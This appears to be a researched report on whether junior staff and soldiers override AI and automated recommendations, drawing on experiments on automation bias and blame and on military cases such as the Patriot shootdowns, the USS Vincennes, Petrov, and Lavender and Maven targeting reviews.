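*Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. In it, 245 people in Britain imagined being new at a consulting firm, where they had to write a market analysis and choose between an AI tool and a senior analyst. The newcomer notices which one the manager usually turns to, or in other versions which one colleagues do, and then makes the same choice or the opposite one. The client dislikes the report in every version. Participants rated how much they regretted the newcomer's choice from 1 to 5.

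The table shows average regret in the versions where other people at the firm usually used the AI.

| What the newcomer did | Manager usually used the AI | Colleagues usually used the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Used the AI too | 4.01 | 3.82 |
| Asked the senior analyst instead | 3.42 | 3.10 |

The bottom row shows 0.32 points more regret in the manager column, as expected if people feared going against a boss more than going against colleagues, but the margin of error on that difference is about 0.43. Across all versions of the story, regret was 0.16 points higher when the manager had set the norm, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.36. Going against the norm raised regret by 0.25 points, which is within that interval, so having a manager set the norm could matter as much as going against it, or not at all.

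Participants regretted using the AI more than asking the analyst even when the manager used it, though by a smaller margin. Using the AI raised regret by 1.14 points when asking the analyst was the norm and by 0.62 points when using the AI was the norm.

Regret is only a rough guide to whether someone would override a machine. Participants read what the newcomer decided rather than choosing for themselves, and they never saw any AI advice that might be wrong. The manager in the story also only used a tool, which is a much weaker signal than a commander's signature on a target list. Kornowicz and colleagues deliberately left out any sign that the manager would approve or disapprove, and they suspect that the story didn't make the manager's higher status clear enough.

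Juniors may not take their example from their bosses. Kornowicz and colleagues cite research in which new employees sometimes conformed more to lower-ranking coworkers, whom they saw as more like themselves. A new lieutenant might likewise learn how to treat a targeting aid from other lieutenants, whatever the colonel says about it.

### Two people, one machine

Airlines put two pilots in a cockpit partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment on training, in which 144 students used an unreliable flying aid, also tested whether a second person catches the machine's mistakes. *Automation bias and errors* (2000) reports that crews of two were as likely as people working alone to miss events the aid didn't announce and to follow its wrong instructions. A parallel study of professional pilots also found that automation bias persisted in crews.

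If crew members had checked independently, crews should have done better. Students with ordinary training followed about 3.8 of the six wrong instructions, or 63%. If two people checked separately and either could stop the error, both would fail about 40% of the time (0.63 × 0.63), so a crew would follow about 2.4 of the six.

The crews were students, so a large difference in rank is unlikely to explain why they missed this benefit. Both members may have stopped checking because the aid reassured them. Each may have left the checking to the other, or one may have noticed a problem and said nothing. Error counts can't show which of these happened.

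The distinction matters because rank can affect only some of the steps. Once a senior has accepted a wrong recommendation, the junior has to notice the error, say so, and persuade the senior to act. The share of errors that survive is:

1 − (chance of noticing × chance of speaking up × chance that the senior listens)

The invented figures below follow 100 wrong recommendations that a senior has already accepted, assuming that the senior listens to 60% of objections.

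| Junior | Notices the error | Speaks up after noticing | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert but reluctant | 60% | 50% | 82 |
| Alert and outspoken | 60% | 100% | 64 |
| Inattentive and reluctant | 10% | 50% | 97 |
| Inattentive and outspoken | 10% | 100% | 94 |

Encouraging juniors to speak up prevents 18 errors when they are alert but only three when they have stopped checking. An army could remove every penalty for disagreeing with a colonel and still see few challenges, because its lieutenants rely on the same machine she does. The small number of challenges would look like deference to rank, even though the lieutenants had found nothing to object to.

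### Asking a senior for help

In intensive care, less experienced doctors were far more likely to want a senior's opinion. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) had 38 doctors treat six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors prescribed doses of two treatments, then saw doses presented as an AI's recommendations and could revise their own. The researchers had written all the recommendations and made two of the six dangerous. The doctors also said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses.

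| Dangerous recommendations | Under 5 years in intensive care | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 79% | 83% |
| Stopped, or asked for a second opinion | 94% | 91% |

Less experienced and more experienced doctors were about equally good at stopping dangerous advice. Across the experiment, though, the less experienced doctors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time and the more experienced doctors 28%. If those requests also count as stopping the advice, the less experienced group let through only 6% of the dangerous recommendations.

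Asking a senior for a second opinion is a safeguard only if the senior hasn't already agreed with the machine. If seniors had approved the advice, and the doctors who wanted a second opinion had therefore let it pass, the share that got through would have risen from 6% to 21% in the less experienced group and from 9% to 17% in the more experienced group. The doctors only said whether they would like a senior's help, and no senior took part, so the experiment can't show how many would have kept challenging the advice after a senior told them the machine was right.

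Festor and colleagues tested pressure from a colleague. For one dangerous recommendation per doctor, a member of the research team playing the bedside nurse made up to three scripted attempts to persuade the doctor not to stop it. Two of the 38 doctors gave in and accepted the recommendation. Both were among the 17 or so less experienced doctors. If experience made no difference, both would come from that group about 19% of the time, so this is weak evidence that juniors give in more easily.

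The experiment probably understates the influence of rank, because a nurse has no authority over a doctor's prescription. It also sorted doctors by years in intensive care, which overlaps with rank but isn't the same. Festor and colleagues say the sample was too small to estimate how often co-workers sway each other.

### Speaking up on the machine's behalf

A machine can also give juniors a reason to contradict people. In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) filmed 45 teams of four intensive-care doctors and nurses treating a simulated patient. Each team had a ventilator that adjusts itself and displays data about the patient's breathing. The researchers coded each time someone consulted the machine, asked a colleague for information, or voiced a doubt about what the team was doing.

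In the better-performing teams, people tended to voice doubts straight after consulting the machine. After asking a colleague for information, people in both the better and the weaker teams voiced doubts less often than the researchers' model predicted. Bienefeld and colleagues reasoned that people fear embarrassment and conflict when they speak up, but may fear them less when they can speak "on behalf of the AI".

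The better teams voiced 5.7 doubts per 20 minutes overall and the weaker teams 4.7, which was not a significant difference. The researchers divided the teams by performance afterwards, so the results can't show that using the machine in this way made teams better. Strong teams may simply be better at reading a ventilator.

The finding is about people who doubt another person's judgment and have a machine's advice to support them. A lieutenant who objects to a target that both the machine and the colonel favour has no such support. If people do find it easier to disagree when a machine backs them, the same machine could make juniors more willing to challenge their seniors when its advice contradicts the seniors' view, and less willing when it agrees.

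### Who takes the blame?

People judge a doctor's decision more kindly when an AI recommended it. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked American and German adults and German doctors to judge a malpractice case in which a cancer patient was harmed after receiving either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. Her doctor had consulted the hospital's AI system and either followed its advice or rejected it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

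Tacconelli and colleagues mainly compare accepting and rejecting the same advice. Grouping their averages by the dose the patient received shows how much the doctor benefited when the machine's advice matched that dose.

| Who judged, and the dose given | AI had recommended that dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US adults, unusual dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |
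| German doctors, standard dose | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German doctors, unusual dose | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults, standard dose | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German adults, unusual dose | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In all six rows, people judged the same dose, with the same harm to the patient, more reasonable when the machine had recommended it than when the doctor had overridden the machine to give it. The difference is statistically significant in four of the rows. The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious typo.

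The differences are small, at most about three-quarters of a point, and every average is above the scale's midpoint. Participants also knew the patient had come to harm, which people deciding at the time would not have known. The vignette described the AI as the hospital's routine system, so every doctor was using a tool the institution had endorsed. Tacconelli and colleagues didn't include a version where the hospital had no view on the AI, so the experiment can't show whether institutional backing increases the penalty for disagreeing.

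The fear of blame can change a decision even when a junior's beliefs stay the same. If w is the chance that the machine is wrong, a junior who cares only about blame should override it when:

w > blame for wrongly overriding / (blame for wrongly overriding + blame for wrongly following)

To minimize blame, a junior who would be blamed equally for wrongly overriding the machine and wrongly following it should override whenever it is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly overriding a colonel's chosen system brings four times as much blame as wrongly following it, the junior should override only when the machine is more than 80% likely to be wrong. A senior's endorsement can raise this threshold both by making an override look like defiance and by letting the junior share the blame for following.

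Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. If a system goes ahead unless someone stops it, a lieutenant who lets a wrong recommendation stand may feel that she has done nothing, while overriding it is plainly her own act.

Worry about other people's opinions can also make people rely less on AI. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an online experiment in which people classified images with AI advice. Those who had reason to worry about how others would see their reliance on AI used its advice 4.5 percentage points less, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points, although the researchers paid them only for being accurate. Social norms against using AI would explain why they used it less. In a unit whose commander has praised the system, the same worry should make people follow it more.

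*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a principle of human oversight that overriding a system should carry "no career cost" where managers measure how fast staff work. Such a promise may do little for lieutenants who don't believe it, just as formal accountability made no significant difference to the pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues.

Organisations can also remove the choice. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), a simulated AI showed participants six ways to resolve a situation. It let them select any of the six, or only four, two or one, with the rest greyed out as unsafe. If a headquarters' software lets an operator select only the approved option, she can't override it there, even if she doubts the colonel's judgment and is brave enough to say so.

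### Reasons to expect juniors to speak up

Many Western armies teach mission command, in which a commander states the aim and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. Under this doctrine, a lieutenant who rejects the machine's recommended target because it doesn't serve the colonel's aim is doing what the colonel wants. Her position is harder if the colonel has ordered her to use the machine's list, because the colonel has then chosen the means as well as the aim.

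Airlines have gone further and trained juniors to contribute. Shively, Lachter and colleagues write that airlines developed crew resource management after a series of accidents in which investigators found the crew at fault. It teaches pilots to ask for their teammates' opinions and use their particular skills, and it later spread to cabin crew, ground staff and medicine. The training should help most with speaking up and listening, the steps that rank affects, but it will do less for a first officer who trusts the autopilot as much as the captain does.

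Some juniors also have authority from their knowledge, which is one of the five sources on the Modern War Institute's list. A lieutenant who understands how a model fails may know more about it than the colonel who approved it. She could explain that a system trained on desert images will struggle in a forest, and the colonel could check this without taking her word for it. Whether this helps juniors challenge their seniors is also untested. Festor and colleagues found that previous experience with AI made no difference to their main results, but only about eight of their 38 doctors had been involved in AI research, and none of them had to convince a superior.

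According to *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students agreed that a doctor's judgement should prevail when it conflicts with a well-tested and accurate algorithm, and 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should. But the question didn't cover disagreements between doctors. A junior who holds the majority view might feel entitled to reject the machine's advice, or might think the judgement of the consultant who approved it should prevail.

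More challenges from juniors would not always lead to better decisions. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. When the AI disagreed with their first diagnosis, professors accepted its answer in 66% of cases, senior residents in 84% and junior residents in 80%. Professors were right in 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected it. The totals imply that junior residents were right in 8 of 48.

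If a superior had pressed those junior residents to follow the AI, they would have lost eight correct diagnoses and might have avoided up to 40 wrong ones. That depends on the AI usually being right, and 96% of the diagnoses that clinicians changed to match this one were correct. With a poor system, the same pressure would do harm, and the superior would need juniors to object to find out how poor it was.

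## Who overrode the machine, and who did not, in real military operations?

In the best-documented military cases, trained and experienced people made serious mistakes, both by trusting wrong machine output and by overlooking correct data.

| Case | What the machine showed | Who decided | Time to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot battery in Kuwait, 2003 | An incoming missile, which was really a British aircraft | The battery's crew | About 1 minute | They fired, killing two people |
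| USS Vincennes, 1988 | An aircraft climbing, as airliners do after take-off | The captain, relying on his crew's reports | Under 4 minutes | He fired, killing 290 people |
| Soviet early-warning bunker, 1983 | An American missile launch that had not happened | The lieutenant colonel on watch | Minutes | He reported a false alarm and was right |

### Patriot crews who trusted the system

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that a symbol on the crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight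 at them. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired.

The battery's crew made a commission error, but they had little evidence against the machine. The Tornado's transponder should have answered the battery's query, but it had a fault that the aircraft's crew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.

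Their check also added less than it seemed to, because asking again and hearing no reply only repeated one of the tests Patriot's software already used to identify hostile missiles.

The Register (2004) quotes a British description of the crew as "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology", while the Ministry of Defence summary calls them fully trained. Both could be true, since a soldier can finish training without having been in combat. The summary criticises the Army's training, which taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They practised against general types of threat and did little work on recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

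Eleven days later, two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to his aircraft carrier. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the pilot bombed the system's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

Kahn and colleagues trace these errors to the Army's instructions as well as its training. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, meaning Patriot fires unless a person stops it. But in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified aircraft, so requiring human approval didn't prevent the error. Breaking Defense quotes John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, as calling an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated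 system".

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found, according to SpaceNews, that the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification equipment and Patriot's inability to combine its radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board's finding that the underlying problem was "not exactly a surprise". If the Army already knew of the weakness, the crews' skill can be only part of the explanation.

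According to *Not by Widgets Alone* in Armed Forces Journal, a team from the Army Research Laboratory recommended giving operators more effective control and reconsidering how much expertise they need. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more emphasis on how armed forces buy and develop software, and applies this explanation to both the Vincennes and Patriot.

### The Vincennes crew trusted one another

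On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The ship's AEGIS combat system tracked aircraft by radar and could guide missiles at them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's recorded data with what the crew remembered.

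The first mistake came when a sailor saw a military code on his equipment and announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. The investigators found that he had selected the airliner as it left the airport, but the part of his equipment that read the code stayed fixed on the airport for almost 90 seconds. It could therefore have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. AEGIS itself recorded only a type of code that airliners use, though military aircraft can use it too.

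In the second mistake, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own display should have shown it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air defence, who was fully qualified and had served on the ship for five years, passed this on without looking at the display in front of him. He said of the sailors who gave him the reports, "I had no reason to doubt them."

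A senior officer accepted the word of much more junior sailors, so an authority gradient doesn't explain this mistake. The investigators thought the petty officer took a leading role partly because he considered the officer coordinating the ship's air defence inexperienced and weak. That officer could have given a second check on the petty officer's reports.

At least one subordinate challenged the identification. He saw the aircraft slowly rising, jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, and the air-defence adviser that it was possibly a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had planned to shoot at 20 nautical miles, but he held his fire at that distance and resisted his adviser's request to attack, because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. Soon afterwards he heard reports that the aircraft was descending, and he fired.

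The captain heard his subordinate's warning, but it didn't change his decision. Rogers had other reasons to worry. The aircraft was flying towards him and had not answered repeated warnings, and intelligence reports had predicted an attack that weekend. He was still fighting the gunboats, and one of his two main guns had jammed. According to Fogarty's timeline, Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

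Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of harm from algorithm aversion, writing that AEGIS correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The official record supports only part of that. Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the inquiry as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that AEGIS was never meant to identify types of aircraft. It showed the correct altitude and code, and people had to interpret them. One of its screens showed the label "F-14" because a crew member had typed it in.

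No one on the Vincennes therefore overrode a machine's recommendation in the strict sense; the crew misread correct data or failed to look at it. The large screens in front of the captain couldn't show the aircraft's height, and he usually left the smaller displays to operators who were better trained to read them. The inquiry concluded that he might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

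The officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal and censured the air-defence adviser. Crowe thought the report probably wasn't pivotal, and the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn. Crowe believed the captain would have had to treat the aircraft as hostile even if nobody had called it an F-14.

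The crew's memories are poor evidence of what they saw. Several remembered a height of about 7,800 feet. The airliner was well above 12,000 feet when the ship fired, and fell through 7,800 feet about 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. The Pentagon's first public account contained the same kind of error. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe had described the aircraft as diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. Without the recordings, investigators might have concluded that the crew had good reason to fire.

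### Another ship saw the same aircraft

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same airliner. Its captain judged that the plane was no threat, based on its course, its lack of radar signals, what an F-14 could do to a ship and what he had seen before. Two of his crew said they had told an officer that it was an airliner carrying pilgrims to the Gulf, but the officer didn't remember hearing this.

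Both captains belonged to the same navy and had access to similar information, so organisation alone can't explain why they disagreed. But the comparison isn't a fair test of their skill, because the airliner wasn't flying toward the Sides, the ship wasn't in a gun battle, and her captain didn't have to decide whether to shoot.

Past experience also gave both ships' crews reason to expect a military aircraft. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area challenged 150 aircraft or vessels by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners. However, the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping was in February. A crew relying on this record should have thought an unknown aircraft was probably military but probably wouldn't attack.

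### Does organisation matter more than skill?

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot and AEGIS because the two systems can do much the same things. Operators of either can identify and engage targets by hand, let the machine identify them, or let it fire by itself unless someone intervenes. The Army encouraged Patriot crews to use the automatic settings, while the Navy preferred human judgement. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft with AEGIS, even in an automatic mode.

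The Patriot cases support the view that organisation matters. The system misidentified allied aircraft in two fatal incidents within two weeks, and the Army had taught all its crews to trust it, so one unusually poor crew could not explain both. The inquiries also found causes that no operator could have fixed in a minute, such as missing codes and broad criteria for identifying missiles.

The comparison with the Navy is much weaker evidence because it rests on a few disasters 15 years apart, in which the crews faced different threats. Nobody has compared how often Army and Navy crews rejected wrong identifications, so the Navy's approach may have prevented many errors, or none. The Vincennes case also doesn't show what happens when sailors distrust a machine, because there is little sign that the ship's crew distrusted theirs.

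Both services also told their people to fire when in doubt. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy manual's instruction that, if time is short and the right identification signal doesn't come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The Vincennes had already labelled its unknown aircraft an assumed enemy. Under such a rule, a crew may shoot at a silent airliner whether it relies on its own judgement or on the machine.

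Researchers could separate the effects of organisation and skill by putting Army and Navy crews with different amounts of experience through the same simulated attacks. They would need to include friendly aircraft with broken transponders and vary whether the default was to fire or to wait.

### Petrov and the satellite warning

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on watch in a bunker outside Moscow, and his job was to report launches to his superiors. *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, explains that the Soviet Union feared retaliation because its military had shot down an airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

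Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He couldn't have launched missiles himself, and his superiors could have rejected his judgement, but they would have had much less time to question the alarm if he had endorsed it.

Petrov had trained as an engineer. In interviews years later, he said the system had shown only a handful of missiles, whereas he expected a real attack to involve many more, and that Soviet ground radar had not confirmed them. He also thought his civilian education had helped, because his colleagues were career soldiers who had learned to obey orders.

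His technical background plausibly explains the override. He knew that the satellites could fail, and he compared their warning with evidence from a separate source, which the Patriot crew could not do. But his explanation comes from memory, and no other officer faced the same alarm. Someone without his training might also have doubted it.

Even an officer with no special insight could have had good reason to disbelieve the machine. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given night was 1 in 10,000, that the system would detect 99% of attacks, and that it gave a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. All three figures are invented. The chance that an alarm was real would be:

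0.0001 × 0.99 / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%

Petrov's one correct override can't show that he was better than others at telling true warnings from false ones, because a colleague who dismissed every alarm would also have been right that night. His reasons suggest that he may have been better, though.

### Who reviews AI-generated targets in Gaza and Iran?

Israel has used two AI decision-support systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected fighters. The main dispute is about how carefully people check Lavender's recommendations. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published interviews with anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. One said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

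The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. The military described what its rules required and the officer described what they had done, so both accounts could be true if officers broke the rules or if practice varied between units. Because the officers were anonymous, outsiders can't check their rank or how typical their experience was.

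Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that reviewers had only seconds to review each name were probably wrong. Citing a 2024 report by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they argue that the way Israel used Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before a strike. On this account, the important decision is made by the commander who sets that threshold rather than the officer who reviews a name.

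Suppose a system's confidence scores are accurate and it recommends 1,000 people. If each has a 95% chance of being a fighter, about 50 will be wrongly identified. If the commander accepts a 90% chance instead, there will be about 100 errors, and reviewers would have to catch half of them to get back to 50. A commander who sets the confidence level without looking at any individual names might therefore affect the number of mistakes more than a careful reviewer does.

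According to Kahn and colleagues, the Maven Smart System helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time in the war against Iran. Before the war, 20 people in a US Army corps had used Maven to do work that took more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq.

If the two teams handled the same number of targets, Maven cut the work per target by about 99%. That figure doesn't show how much of the saving, if any, came from less checking rather than faster searches for information. The reported speed of the campaign is also weak evidence of how long reviews took. Software may gather the facts and get a target to a commander in minutes, but the commander may then spend an hour on it or approve it at once.

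US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, as Kahn (2025) explains in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. That wording sets no minimum review time or reviewer rank. To tell whether people were exercising judgment, investigators would need to know how many recommendations each reviewer received, how long they spent on each, and how many they rejected.

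Even after a confirmed disaster, it may be unclear whether people or machines were at fault. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* discusses the loss of three F-15 fighters to friendly fire. The article leaves open whether a Patriot battery or a Kuwaiti jet shot them down, and whether their identification signals failed or someone missed the signals.

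### Cases that leave no record

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often people override machines, because investigators rarely hear about decisions that cause no harm. Following or overriding a machine can each turn out well or badly, and these four results leave very different records.

| | Person follows the machine | Person overrides the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is right | A success, which armed forces may count but seldom study | A missed threat, which may look like the enemy's success |
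| Machine is wrong | A disaster, followed by an inquiry | Usually nothing happens, and often nobody records it |

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a review of human control in air defence, mainly examines the Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns, and the destruction of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. Cases like these can show how a crew and a machine fail together. But they leave out the missiles that trusting crews stopped and the friendly aircraft that sceptical crews spared, so they can't show whether trusting crews do worse overall than sceptical ones.

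Correct deference is just as easy to overlook. US Navy pilots taking off from aircraft carriers keep their hands off the control stick while a computer sets the aircraft's angle, because correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. Kahn cites this as a case where the system is more trustworthy than even elite pilots. Someone who studied only accidents would have little reason to notice the many launches where pilots rightly left the computer alone.

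Some correct overrides are known only from personal accounts. The Register quotes a witness who was with a Patriot unit when a representative of Raytheon, the company that makes the system, burst through the door shouting "Don't shoot!" If the crew held their fire because of him, they avoided a mistake that would have led to an inquiry.

We can't work out how readily the Patriot crews of 2003 believed false warnings without knowing how many they ignored. Breaking Defense counts 11 launches, two of which brought down allied aircraft, so about 18% of the decisions to fire were wrong. If crews ignored two other false warnings, they acted on half of all the false warnings they received. If they ignored 38, they acted on only 5%, a lower rate than the 8% or so of wrong recommendations that West Point cadets followed.
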